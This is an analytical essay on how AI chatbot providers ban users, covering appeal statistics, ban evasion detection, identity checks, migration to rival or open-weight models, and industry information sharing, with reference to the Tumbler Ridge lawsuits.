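In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 10.6% of the bans that users appealed and 0.37% of all bans. Neither figure is the error rate, because only about one banned user in 29 appealed. Some of the rest knew they had broken the rules, and others may have opened a new account or expected an appeal to fail. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as Anthropic's reviewers judged appealed ones to be, the company wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in those six months. The real number is probably much lower, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal.

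The reviewers also make mistakes, such as rejecting a sound appeal or readmitting someone dangerous. OpenAI's decision to restore the man's account in August 2025 would count as a corrected error in statistics like these, but restoring it may have been a mistake.

The Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in *Mathews*. The two sides' figures for the share of benefit decisions that officials later reversed ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only appealed ones. The Court said that statistics alone rarely provide a satisfactory measure of fairness.

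Comparisons between companies are no more reliable. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission. In late 2025, YouTube reversed 9.6% and the shopping site SHEIN 93.5%. SHEIN probably removes many products as a precaution and restores them once the seller sends the right document, so it is unlikely to be wrong ten times as often as YouTube. To measure the error rate, an independent reviewer with access to the chats would have to examine a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed.

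### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests to ban someone, and 80% of them are justified. Its reviewers grant 90% of the justified requests and 10% of the unjustified ones. They ban 7,200 people rightly and 200 wrongly, so 2.7% of the bans are wrong. They also turn away 800 people who needed help.

If only half of the requests are justified, the same reviewers ban 4,500 people rightly and 500 wrongly, so 10% of the bans are wrong. The reviewers are as careful as before, but more of the requests are unjustified. A provider's bans could therefore become less accurate after it opens an easy online form, even if its staff and rules stay the same. For comparison, about one in nine stalking reports were judged to be false in the older research.

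A falsely accused person faces the same one-in-ten risk in both cases. They benefit only if the reviewers get better at recognising unjustified requests.

Appeals would correct some of these mistakes. Take the 7,400 bans in the first case, and suppose that half of the wrongly banned people appeal and 60% of those appeals succeed. Suppose also that a tenth of the rightly banned people appeal and 5% of those appeals succeed. The provider then receives 820 appeals and grants 96 of them, or 11.7%. Those 96 are 1.3% of all bans, while the true error rate was 2.7%. After the appeals, 140 people are still wrongly banned, and 36 rightly banned people have regained access.

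### Research on wrongful bans

Research from 2026 offers few real numbers to replace these assumptions. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) uses EU data to estimate that participating platforms suspended more than 20 million accounts a month in the second half of 2025 and closed another 10 million, most of them at Meta. The data do not show how many of those decisions were wrong.

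Grimm's experience helps explain why people stop appealing. In 2021, Twitter locked Grimm's account over a post that looked forward to oil executives facing the death penalty. The appeal form seemed to allow no more text than a tweet. Twitter rejected the first appeal with a template that nobody had filled in, and left a second unanswered for three weeks. Grimm gave up and clicked a button to delete the post and admit to breaking the rules. One researcher's account cannot show how common this is, and Twitter arguably had a point about the post. But in the company's statistics, Grimm would look like a user who accepted the decision.

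The largest collection of complaints about AI may miss many wrongful bans. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gathered 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI, but told their software to leave out posts that contained only generic complaints about account access. That was reasonable for a study of what AI systems do to people, but it probably excluded posts saying only that a chatbot company had banned the writer by mistake.

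Better data may become available. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that ChatGPT's designation will let approved researchers request internal data from OpenAI to study risks to the public. Researchers might be able to use this access to study bans, since the Act counts harm to fundamental rights among those risks.

### Explaining a ban without exposing the victim

Automattic, the company behind the blogging service WordPress.com, tells users about complaints against them unless the law forbids it, according to its *Transparency Report Update* (2026). Telling the user works well when the complaint is about defamation in a public blog post. It is riskier when the complaint is about stalking, because a stalker who learns that his former partner has reported him may go to her house.

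OpenAI's European terms take account of this danger. The company makes reasonable efforts to warn users before it closes an account, so that they can export their data, unless it reasonably believes that continued access would cause harm. This exception covers the timing of the notice but does not settle how much the user should be told afterwards.

The provider can avoid much of the problem by basing the ban on the user's own chats wherever possible. If a complaint leads it to chats in which the user produced reports scoring and disparaging a private individual, it can tell him that producing them broke the rule against harassment. He can dispute that without seeing the complaint. He may still guess who reported him, so the provider should warn every requester of this risk before she submits the form and let her decide whether to go ahead.

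Sometimes only the victim could have supplied the decisive evidence, so disclosing it would reveal its source. British courts dealt with a harsher form of this problem after 2005, when the government could place terrorism suspects under control orders based on secret evidence. The orders could restrict a suspect's movements, visitors and internet use. A security-cleared lawyer saw the evidence and argued on the suspect's behalf, but normally could not discuss it with him. In 2009, the House of Lords ruled that the suspect must also be told enough about the allegations to give his lawyers effective instructions.

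A provider could tell the user the substance of the allegation, then give the full file to an employee outside the original team and ask them to argue his side. If it cannot safely tell him even the substance, it can still justify a short suspension, but it should leave a permanent ban to a court, which can also order him to stay away from the victim.

### Penalties without an end date

On January 7, 2021, the day after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Facebook suspended President Donald Trump indefinitely. The company referred the case to its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that it had set up and funded to review its decisions. Trump was able to submit a statement. In May the board agreed that Facebook was right to suspend him, because his posts had praised people engaged in violence, but it objected to a penalty with no time limit and no criteria for lifting it. Facebook's rules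 allowed temporary and permanent suspensions, but not indefinite ones.

The board gave Facebook six months to choose a proportionate penalty that followed its own rules. It also advised the company to assess the danger before any temporary suspension ended, and to extend the suspension for another fixed period if the danger was still serious. In June, Facebook set Trump's suspension at two years, counted from January 7. It let him back in early 2023, after deciding that the risk had fallen enough.

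Few chatbot users will have a panel of experts examine their case, and Trump's posts were public, so the board could read them without invading anyone's privacy. But the board's objection to open-ended penalties applies equally to private users. OpenAI's offer to suspend the man in Doe's case "pending a full review" had no published deadline. A fixed period would have been better for both, because he could not know what would end the suspension and Doe could not be sure that OpenAI wouldn't lift it the next day.

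An emergency suspension could last up to three weeks, as California's emergency gun orders do, and then lapse unless the provider confirmed it after hearing from the user. A confirmed ban might last a year. But the harassment can resume when the ban ends, and a victim who has to reapply every year can never put the matter behind her. The provider should therefore start the review itself, check whether the user has tried to return, and ask the victim for new information only if she is willing to give it. A permanent ban is easier to justify for someone who returned after an earlier ban and resumed the harassment.

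### Refusing content about one person

A provider can sometimes protect the victim without banning the user, by blocking him from producing anything about her. That block would give a victim most of what she needs if her main problem is a stream of official-looking reports.

OpenAI has already blocked certain names in ChatGPT, though for all users at once. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write one of these names. One was Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had earlier accused of sexual harassment, citing an article that did not exist. Another was "David Mayer", which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. Many people share that name, and the block hindered anyone using ChatGPT to write about any of them.

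A block on a single account would inconvenience far fewer people. A language model given a short description of the victim could recognise her from the context, even if the man harassing her avoided her name. But the provider would have to store her details alongside his account and keep him from extracting them. He would also soon notice that she was the only person ChatGPT refused to discuss, which would tell him roughly what she had complained about.

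Some of what he wants to write about her may be legitimate. He might need to answer her application for a protective order, or want to talk through the end of the relationship. The provider could permit conversation but refuse to produce letters, reports and images, which he could send to other people. He could still spend the night discussing her with the chatbot, so the measure suits a user who harasses someone with documents better than one whose beliefs are becoming more dangerous.

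The provider could go further and switch off file uploads, so that he could not submit her photographs or old messages, or have an employee check long documents before he receives them. Each of these restrictions is easier to reverse than a ban and harms the user less if it is a mistake. If he keeps trying to get round a restriction, the provider can read the attempts in his chats, and they are much better grounds for a complete ban than the original complaint.

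## Can a provider keep a banned person out?

A ban on a person works only if the provider recognises them when they return under another account. OpenAI failed to recognise Jesse Van Rootselaar, the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

### The second account at Tumbler Ridge

After OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, she opened another. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company found the second account only after the police had named her as the attacker, and that it then shared it with them.

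OpenAI already had a system meant to catch people who open a new account after a ban for violence. O'Leary promised to strengthen it, concentrate on the most dangerous offenders, and periodically reassess how alarming a conversation must be before the software flags it. She also wrote that OpenAI would report Van Rootselaar's first account to the police under its newer criteria. In her letter, she does not explain why the system missed Van Rootselaar or say how many returning users it catches.

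No public evidence shows that the shooter used any skill to evade the ban, though the headline of paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) implies some. Dupré, in *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter*, reads O'Leary's letter as apparently admitting that the second account was in the shooter's real name. That is plausible, since the name led OpenAI to the account, but the letter does not quite say so, and the name might have appeared in an email address or a payment record. OpenAI could have linked the two accounts in 2025 with a simple comparison if both carried her name. If only the second did, the company may have had nothing to match until the police released the name.

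### Did OpenAI tell banned users how to return?

The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived gunshot wounds to the head and neck, argues that OpenAI never really banned the attacker. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, their lawsuit cites an OpenAI help page about deactivated accounts, which allegedly explained how to register again immediately with another email address.

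Duffy reports in *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* that an OpenAI spokesperson disputed this, saying that the email OpenAI sends to deactivated users contains nothing about creating a new account. That may be true, but the allegation is about the company's website, so the spokesperson left most of it unanswered.

The families' claim has weaknesses too. The passage Dupré quotes from the lawsuits refers to the time since the "deletion" of an account, a word companies normally use when customers close their own accounts. OpenAI may have written the advice for people who left voluntarily and then carelessly given it to people it had removed. A later version of the page, in use in mid-2026, directs deactivated users to an appeal form. Nothing in the news reports indicates that Van Rootselaar read the advice, and she hardly needed it to think of opening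 another account, so the page is better evidence of how seriously OpenAI took its bans than of how she got back in.

The Gebala suit asks for a court order as well as damages. Duffy describes an order that would require OpenAI to stop users from creating new accounts if it had deactivated their old ones for discussing violence. Newsday describes the order as covering accounts that OpenAI deactivated for violent misuse. The second version is safer because a crime novelist also discusses violence, and if OpenAI deactivated her account by mistake, the first version would bar her from opening another.

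Either version would go further than the order in Doe's case, which covered one man for three weeks. It would also be difficult to obey fully, because no provider can guarantee that a banned person will never return. A judge could instead require particular steps, such as comparing new accounts with the details of banned ones, and have an independent monitor test whether those steps work. The families have asked for such monitoring.

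### Where the lawsuits stand

Seven families sued in the San Francisco federal court in April 2026. Bond reported that thirty people who were at the school during the attack, including students and teachers, sued on September 2. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss by September 18.

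OpenAI has argued that British Columbia is the better place to hear the cases. The individual plaintiffs respond that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that the province's wrongful death rules could allow some families to recover little more than funeral costs.

There were 41 suits by November, including claims by the province and the local school district. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court on November 18 to dismiss them all. The company argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. No ruling on the motion had appeared by early December.

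Judge Jacqueline Corley ordered the chat logs unsealed and set their release for December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs may show how soon after the ban Van Rootselaar returned, which would help show how much the ban achieved. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the federal law on stored communications applies to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, providers will have a weaker legal reason for refusing to show a victim what a banned user wrote, though the user's privacy would still be a good reason for caution.

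### How a provider links two accounts

To recognise a banned person who returns, a provider compares a new account's details with those of banned accounts, but each detail can also match somebody else.

| What the provider compares | Who else may match |
|---|---|
| Email address | Someone who shares a family or office address |
| Phone number | A relative on the same contract, or the number's next owner |
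| Payment card | A spouse or employer who pays for several accounts |
| Device and network | Housemates, or students at the same library computers |
| Subjects and writing style | People with the same interests, or the victim |

Providers usually combine several of these into a score, because one shared detail proves very little. Two accounts on one home network probably belong to two family members, but if they also share a payment card and resume the same unfinished document, they probably belong to one person.

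A provider can sometimes recognize a banned person by what they write. If the man in Doe's case opened a new account and returned to his calculation of 400 million suffocations in the womb, OpenAI could probably identify him without his name. But to find him that way, it would have to search the conversations of people it had no reason to suspect. A search for Doe's name would also return conversations by Doe, her relatives and her lawyers, if they used ChatGPT to deal with the case.

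The provider can miss the banned person or block somebody else by mistake. Making the software less strict about what counts as a match makes the first error less common and the second more common.

Suppose people open ten million accounts in a month, and banned users open 1,000 of them. Software that catches 90% of the banned users' accounts and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would flag 900 banned users and about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one flagged account in 12 would belong to a banned user. A stricter setting might catch 60% and wrongly flag one in 100,000. It would flag 600 banned users and about 100 innocent people, and the other 400 banned users would get back in.

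A ban on one named man is different. There is at most one person to find, so even with the stricter setting, nearly all of the 100 or so accounts flagged in a month would belong to strangers. An employee could check them by hand, starting with the registration details and reading conversations only if those matched. The provider couldn't do this for every banned spammer, so it makes sense to reserve it for court orders and users it has found to be dangerous.

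### Returning editors on Wikipedia

The best measurements of ban evasion, in which a banned person returns through another account, come from Wikipedia. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) covers 8,551 pairs of accounts, each made up of a banned account and a later one the same person used to evade the ban. The later accounts tended to resemble the banned ones in their usernames, the pages they edited and the language they used.

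The researchers trained software on these similarities and tested it at different stages. In one test, it tried to predict which malicious users would evade a ban before any had returned, and scored 0.78. The score is the chance that the software ranks a randomly chosen evader above a randomly chosen non-evader, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In another test, it tried to spot returning users soon after they opened a new account, and scored 0.85.

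The software did best at matching a returning account to the banned one. It nearly always put the right account first in its list of candidates, scoring 0.97 on a different scale, which gives 1 point when the right account comes first, 1/2 when it comes second and 1/3 when it comes third.

That last result is encouraging for someone like Doe, because the provider already knows whom to look for. But the task assumed that the new account belonged to a returning user, which is hard to establish at sign-up. A score of 0.85 would be far too low for automatic blocking when only one new account in 10,000 belongs to a banned person.

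The pairs also included only people Wikipedia had caught. Anyone who changed their habits enough to escape notice was missing from the data, so the software would probably do worse against evaders as a whole. Wikipedia's volunteers can compare edits that are already public, but a chatbot company that copied the method would have to compare private conversations.

### Banned profiles on dating apps

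Dating apps are a closer comparison in one respect, because victims often ask them to remove a particular man. In 2025 the Dating Apps Reporting Project, a group of investigative journalists, published tests of how well Match Group kept banned users off its apps, which include Tinder and Hinge. The journalists found that people banned from Tinder could soon rejoin it with the same name, birthday and profile photographs, and could use the same details to join Match Group's other apps.

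Those details should have been easy to match, and Match Group had kept a central record of users accused of assault since 2019, so the failure had little to do with technical limits. The tests show that a company can announce permanent bans for years without making the simplest comparisons. They don't show how many banned people return, since the journalists were trying to get back in. Outsiders should similarly test OpenAI's promise to detect repeat offenders.

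Tinder has since begun requiring new users in several countries to pass a face check. The user records a short video, and software checks that a live person is in front of the camera, that the face matches the profile photos, and that the same face is not already used on other accounts. Match Group said in October 2025 that where it had tried the check, users' exposure to "bad actors" fell by more than 60% and reports of them fell by more than 40%.

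Those are large reductions, but "bad actors" includes bots and scammers who run many false profiles. A face check is particularly good at stopping them, because a bot has no face to show and a scammer has only one face to use for many profiles. Match Group did not say how many people banned for assault tried to return, or how many of them the check stopped. A stalker who wants one private account with a chatbot also has no profile photographs to compare with his face.

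### What an identity check adds

Identity verification ties an account to a real person. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card, and software reads the name, date of birth and document number and checks that the document looks genuine. The user then takes a live picture or video, which the software compares with the photograph on the document. This makes it harder to use someone else's document.

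With these two steps, the provider can identify a new applicant. To recognise someone it has already banned, it also needs a stored marker, such as a scrambled version of the person's document number or a set of facial measurements. The provider can check new applicants against these markers without keeping a picture of anyone's passport.

The provider can store such a marker only if it has already checked the person's identity. If the person gave only an email address before being banned, the provider has nothing to compare with a passport shown later. A requester can sometimes supply the missing details, as Doe's lawyers did when they gave OpenAI the man's identity. A full name and date of birth are usually enough to recognise a banned person who shows an identity document.

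A victim's photograph of the man would be a worse starting point. She might be wrong about who holds the account, or an abusive requester might supply a picture of the woman who left him. The law can also be an obstacle. Illinois requires a private company to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and a man the company is trying to exclude is unlikely to give it.

Matching faces against a long list also produces more errors than comparing two pictures. Suppose software matches two different people once in a million comparisons. If a provider compares each new user with 100,000 banned people, almost 10% of innocent users will match somebody on the list. With ten million new users a month, that is nearly a million people a month. If the list contains only one man, about ten new users a month will match him. A provider with a long list should therefore also compare names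 and dates of birth before it blocks anyone.

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many face recognition systems wrongly matched people of African and East Asian descent far more often than people of European descent. Newer systems are better, but a provider should still check how well its own system works for different groups, because a wrong match would lead it to treat an innocent person as dangerous.

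Even a perfect identity check cannot show who is using the account a month later. A banned person's brother can verify his own account and then hand over the laptop. Gambling companies' identity checks at login have the same limit. A provider could ask for a new photo of the user's face every day, but few customers would accept that to keep one banned person out.

### What AI companies ask of their users

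No leading AI company appears to demand an identity document from every adult who uses its chatbot. OpenAI checks the identity or age of only some users. If a customer in Italy doesn't complete an age check within 60 days, OpenAI disables the account until they do. Since 2025, it has also required some businesses that build on its models to verify themselves with a government document before using the most advanced ones.

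In 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government ID, sometimes with a live selfie. Google may ask for an ID, a selfie or a payment card when its software classifies an account holder as a minor.

Many of these checks concern age rather than identity. Software can estimate from a selfie that someone is over 18 without identifying him, and if the company then deletes the picture, it cannot recognise him next time. Deleting the picture is better for privacy but makes the check useless for enforcing a ban.

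OpenAI also began letting people use a basic version of ChatGPT without an account in April 2024. While that option exists, a person whose account is banned loses his saved conversations and paid features but can still use the basic version. It may be less useful to someone who spends thousands of hours on one project, but it can still write a letter. A court that orders a company to deny a man all its products should therefore ask how the company will handle use without an account. Requiring everyone to log in would be a disproportionate way to exclude one person.

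Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, puts the one-time cost of established verification services at under $2 per user. Checking a billion users could cost as much as $2 billion, although a company with that many users could surely negotiate a lower price. Checking only 10,000 people suspected of returning after a ban would cost at most $20,000. The staff who deal with failed checks and complaints would probably cost more than the checks.

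### The price for everyone else

If every user had to show an identity document, people who have done nothing wrong could no longer ask questions anonymously. A teenager might stop asking about his sexuality, and an employee might not ask whether her company's accounts look fraudulent. A woman planning to leave a violent husband might worry that he would find out. Some of these people would be wrong about the risk of exposure, but they would still lose the help.

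Verification companies and their customers also lose data. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had breached a company that handled its customer support and may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Users had sent these in to challenge decisions about their age. Someone whom an AI company mistook for a banned person would likewise hand over a passport to correct the company's error.

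A smaller leak was arguably worse for the people involved. Tea is an app where women warn each other about men they have dated. In July 2025 it exposed about 13,000 selfies and identity photographs that women had submitted to join, although it had told users it would delete them. Some of those women had joined because they feared a particular man. A rule requiring identity checks to protect stalking victims could similarly put at risk the documents of victims who use the chatbot themselves.

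Some people have no document to show. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people worldwide lack official proof of identity, and many more have an expired document or one in a former name. Refugees may have left their documents behind, and an abusive partner may withhold his victim's passport. Wybitul acknowledges similar problems with unequal access to credentials and suggests manual approval for people who face them.

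These drawbacks seem too great to accept just to exclude a small number of people. A judge should not order a company to identify hundreds of millions of users to enforce a ban on one person. Universal checks might be worth having for other reasons, such as protecting children or preventing weapons misuse, and a provider that already had them could also use them to enforce bans.

### Checking only suspected returners

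A provider could ask for an identity document only when a new account closely resembles a banned one. Wybitul proposes something similar for dangerous knowledge, where only people who asked for restricted material would have to verify themselves. He estimates that even checking every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Checks on people suspected of returning after a ban could affect a far smaller share of users.

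The provider would pause the new account, explain that it resembled one the provider had closed, and ask the user for an identity document. If the document showed a different person, the provider would restore access and delete the document. If it showed the banned person, the provider would close the account and tell him how to appeal. The provider should not name the banned person in its explanation, since an innocent housemate has no right to know that someone he lives with is banned for stalking.

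How well this works depends mainly on the first step. In the earlier example, the looser setting flagged about 10,000 innocent people a month. If one in ten of them had no document or refused to send one, 1,000 innocent people would lose access, which is more than the 900 returners the provider would catch. With the stricter setting, about ten innocent people would lose access and the provider would catch at most 600 returners. The stricter setting is fairer, even though it lets more banned people back in.

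Someone without identity documents should have another way to show that he is not the banned person, such as a video call with an employee or a letter from a shelter or social worker. Each alternative gives a determined liar another chance to get back in, but a returning stalker who has to speak to an employee on camera takes a considerable risk, especially if a court has also ordered him to stay away from the service.

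The provider could accept more false matches when it looks for the most dangerous people. It could reasonably check a doubtful match with someone banned for planning a shooting but ignore an equally doubtful match with someone banned for spam. If OpenAI had done this in 2025, it might have found Van Rootselaar's second account months before the Tumbler Ridge attack. The company could then have reconsidered whether to call the police, which might have mattered more than closing the account.

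## What if the person moves to a rival or open-weight model?

Even if OpenAI had caught Van Rootselaar's second account, it could have barred her only from its own products. She could have turned to Gemini, Claude or Grok, or downloaded an open-weight model and run it at home. Moving to another provider, or to a model no provider controls, is called displacement. In a February 2026 report, OpenAI noted that malicious users may use different AI models at different points in their work.

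Many people already have a second chatbot. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI* (2026), and about half said they used chatbots. ChatGPT was used by 44%, Gemini by 24%, Microsoft's Copilot by 17% and Meta AI by 14%. The ChatGPT and Gemini figures add up to 68%, so at least 18% of adults must use both, or about four in ten ChatGPT users. The real overlap is probably larger, because some chatbot users use neither. However, Pew asked which chatbots people "ever" use, so the figures include people who barely know their second one.

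### What happened after social media bans

Researchers have studied displacement most closely on social media. *Evaluating the effectiveness of deplatforming as a moderation strategy on Twitter* (Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues, 2021) examined tweets from before and after Twitter banned three public figures, including the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. Tweets mentioning the three fell by about 90%, and their supporters posted somewhat less and in slightly less toxic language. But the study covered only Twitter, so it could not show what the three or their supporters did on other platforms.

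Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two groups that moved to their own websites after Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, acted against them. In November 2017 Reddit banned r/Incels, whose members were men who believed that their looks doomed them to rejection. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. The researchers compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after, using more than six million posts and comments.

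After the move, daily posts dropped by 55% of their earlier average among the Trump supporters and by 73% among the incels. Both groups also attracted fewer newcomers. The percentages come from fitting a line to the daily figures on each side of the move and measuring the jump between the two lines.

Those percentages describe the sudden drop, and the totals for the whole period are much less impressive. The incels wrote about 358,000 posts and comments on Reddit in the 120 days before the ban and about 411,000 on their own site in the 120 days after it, even though the ban shrank the number of people writing from about 18,000 to 2,300. Reddit's measures also shrank the Trump supporters' group, but the remaining members wrote only about 10% less than the whole group had before. The protests over George Floyd's killing probably increased their posting towards the end.

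The researchers also traced 8,651 Trump supporters and 286 incels who kept the same username. On average, the Trump supporters posted a little over half as much on the new site as they had on Reddit, and the incels about 70% as much. The heaviest posters cut back most, to about a quarter of their earlier activity. Some of that drop would have happened without a move, because people selected for an unusually busy period tend to post less afterwards.

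The Trump supporters also became more hostile. Among their posts about favourite targets such as Democrats, the share that software rated as toxic jumped to 42% above its earlier level, then slowly declined. The incels' posts showed no clear change in toxicity.

After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, studied the effects in a panel of more than 500,000 active users. Misinformation fell among the removed users and the people who had followed them. The number of people in the panel sharing material from QAnon, a conspiracy movement, fell from about 650 to about 200 in two weeks. The researchers could not tell how much of the decline the removals caused, because the attack also changed what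 people were posting.

Later work suggests that people banned from a site get less attention online overall, even though they can move to another site. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) used Google searches and Wikipedia page views to measure interest across the whole internet. It estimates that a year after a ban, searches for the banned person were 63% lower and page views 43% lower than they would have been without the ban. The paper also cites studies of banned Twitter users who reappeared on Gab, a site with looser rules, as evidence that bans can backfire.

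A small group of people can get worse after a ban even if behavior improves on average. Reddit banned about 2,000 forums in June 2020, and *The Great Ban* (2024) tracked about 17,000 of their users. About 16% left Reddit. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, but toxicity rose by more than 70% among 5% of users. Someone a victim has reported as dangerous may be more likely than most to be in that 5%.

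### A private user has no audience to lose

Most of these studies measure how much of their audience banned people lose. A ban hurts Alex Jones because he needs listeners, and many of them will not follow him to a smaller site. A person who talks to a chatbot in private has no audience there to lose. Doe's family and clients would have received the reports about her no matter which chatbot wrote them.

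The figures for people who kept their usernames are more relevant, because they show what individuals did after moving. But those people were writing for other members, and may have written less because they had fewer readers. Someone whose delusions a chatbot encourages is writing to the chatbot, and a rival's chatbot will answer immediately, though it might be more or less sceptical than the old one.

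### How much harm does a ban avoid?

A simple formula shows how displacement affects the value of a ban:

Harm avoided = k × (1 − s × r)

Here k is the chance that the ban holds, meaning that the person does not get back in through another account. Of the people kept out, s is the share who move elsewhere, and r is the harm they do there relative to the harm they did before. Under the formula's assumptions, people who get back in cause as much harm as before, and people who are kept out and don't move elsewhere cause none.

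All the values in the table are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for chatbots.

| k (ban holds) | s (move elsewhere) | r (relative harm there) | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 52% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 53% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 2 | −14% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | −20% |

In the first row, making the ban impossible to evade would raise the harm avoided from 36% to 52%. Halving the share of people who move elsewhere would help about as much. In the last two rows, the ban increases total harm, and better enforcement increases it further because more people move to a more dangerous system. When s is 0.6, a ban increases total harm if r exceeds about 1.67.

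A value that high is possible but probably unusual. Someone who changes chatbots loses his saved conversations, and the new model may be less capable or more cautious. But he may also find a model that agrees with him more readily, or take revenge on the person he thinks reported him, and his old provider can no longer see what he is planning. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI could not have referred someone who had moved to a model on his own computer, so a provider has good reason to consider calling the police before it bans a person who seems about to attack someone.

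The formula counts only harm that the chatbot contributes to, so it does not count a stalker's phone calls. It also leaves out the harm to the excluded person. Its assumption about people who get back in may overstate or understate the harm they do, since some will behave more carefully to avoid another ban and others will return angrier.

### Open-weight models

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, they can run it without a login, so there is no account to close and no record for a company to search. The model still works if its developer withdraws it, and users can retrain it to remove its refusals.

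Running the largest open-weight models takes expensive equipment, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can ban a customer like any other provider. Smaller models run on an ordinary laptop. Someone who needs expert help with a weapon would find them a poor substitute, but they could write a stalker's letters or an official-looking report that scores a woman's integrity at 26%, which takes much less skill. Open-weight models therefore weaken bans for harassment more than bans for technically difficult crimes.

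Still, a person has to know that open-weight models exist, choose one and install it. A practised user can do this in a few minutes, but many people would give up or never think of it. A man who had used ChatGPT for thousands of hours would probably manage, especially if another chatbot gave him instructions.

Governments could restrict the release of open-weight models, but much of the industry opposes that. EMARKETER's *Tech alliance over open-source models could lower costs and reduce vendor lock-in* reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies wrote a letter asking regulators to avoid "premature restrictions", and that Google and OpenAI later signed it. Stopping a few dangerous people from using these models would also be a weak reason to take them away from everyone else. A court can instead order one person not to use them, as the English court did with Anthony Dover.

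### What Uber and Lyft share about drivers

Providers could make it harder for banned people to switch to another company's chatbot by sharing their names with each other. Uber and Lyft, the two main US ride-hailing companies, began doing this with drivers in March 2021. Before then, a driver Uber had removed for sexual assault could apply to Lyft, and a criminal record check might find nothing because many victims never go to the police.

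Under the rules described in *Sharing to Build a Safer Industry* (West, 2021), Uber and Lyft share information about drivers removed for five serious categories of sexual misconduct or for physical assaults that cause a death. The sexual offences range from kissing someone without consent to rape, according to CNN's *Uber, Lyft to share names of drivers deactivated over sexual assault*. Other transport and delivery companies can join under these rules if they classify incidents in the same way and meet standards for accuracy, fairness and privacy.

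HireRight, a background check company, runs the exchange. Fortune (2021) reported that the companies used a third party because of possible legal concerns about competitors seeing each other's personnel matters. HireRight's *What is the Industry Sharing Safety Program?* explains that HireRight receives only the data it needs to match a driver across companies and does not see the complaint. The company that removed the driver reviews the complaint and judges whether it is credible, and a driver who wants details has to ask that company.

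This protects the victim's privacy but makes mistakes hard to correct. US law lets people dispute errors in a background report, and the company that produced it must normally investigate within about 30 days. HireRight can check whether Uber removed the driver, but if Uber did so because it believed a false complaint, the record is accurate and the check doesn't help the driver.

### How mistakes would spread

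A shared list of chatbot users would spread mistakes in the same way. In the earlier example with assumed numbers, a provider wrongly banned 200 people out of 7,400. If four competitors copied its list, those 200 people would each lose five services instead of one. A translator wrongly banned from ChatGPT might then lose her job, rather than just having the inconvenience of switching to Claude.

The list would also make false accusations more effective. An abusive husband could get his wife excluded by every provider that used it by deceiving only the least careful one. Each provider could also match an entry to the wrong person.

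### Lantern shares warnings

Lantern is a more cautious system for sharing information about child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched it in 2023. A company that finds abuse on its service can send other participating companies a "signal", such as a web address, the digital fingerprint of an illegal image, or account details.

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 31 participating companies at the end of 2025 and 983,602 signals shared during the year. Only 6,941 of the signals (0.7%) were account information, and nearly all the rest were web addresses and digital fingerprints. The companies reported acting against at least 31,504 accounts as a result, including accounts at Roblox that belonged to a user it had banned earlier. This suggests that companies that share information can catch people whom one company alone would miss. The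 report does not count accounts closed by mistake, so it cannot show how accurate the system is.

A company that receives a signal has to investigate and find a violation of its own rules before it bans someone or takes other action. Companies must pass vetting, sign a legal agreement and complete training every year, and they delete old signals on a schedule. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, recommended an advisory board and quality checks, and suggested exploring outside audits.

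The requirement to find a fresh violation protects people from other companies' mistakes, but it would limit how much such a system could help a stalking victim. Suppose OpenAI told Anthropic about the man in Doe's case. If he had just opened a Claude account and asked about his taxes, Anthropic would have found no violation and left the account open. The warning would not have kept him out, though Anthropic could have watched for reports about Doe and stopped him after the first one rather than after dozens.

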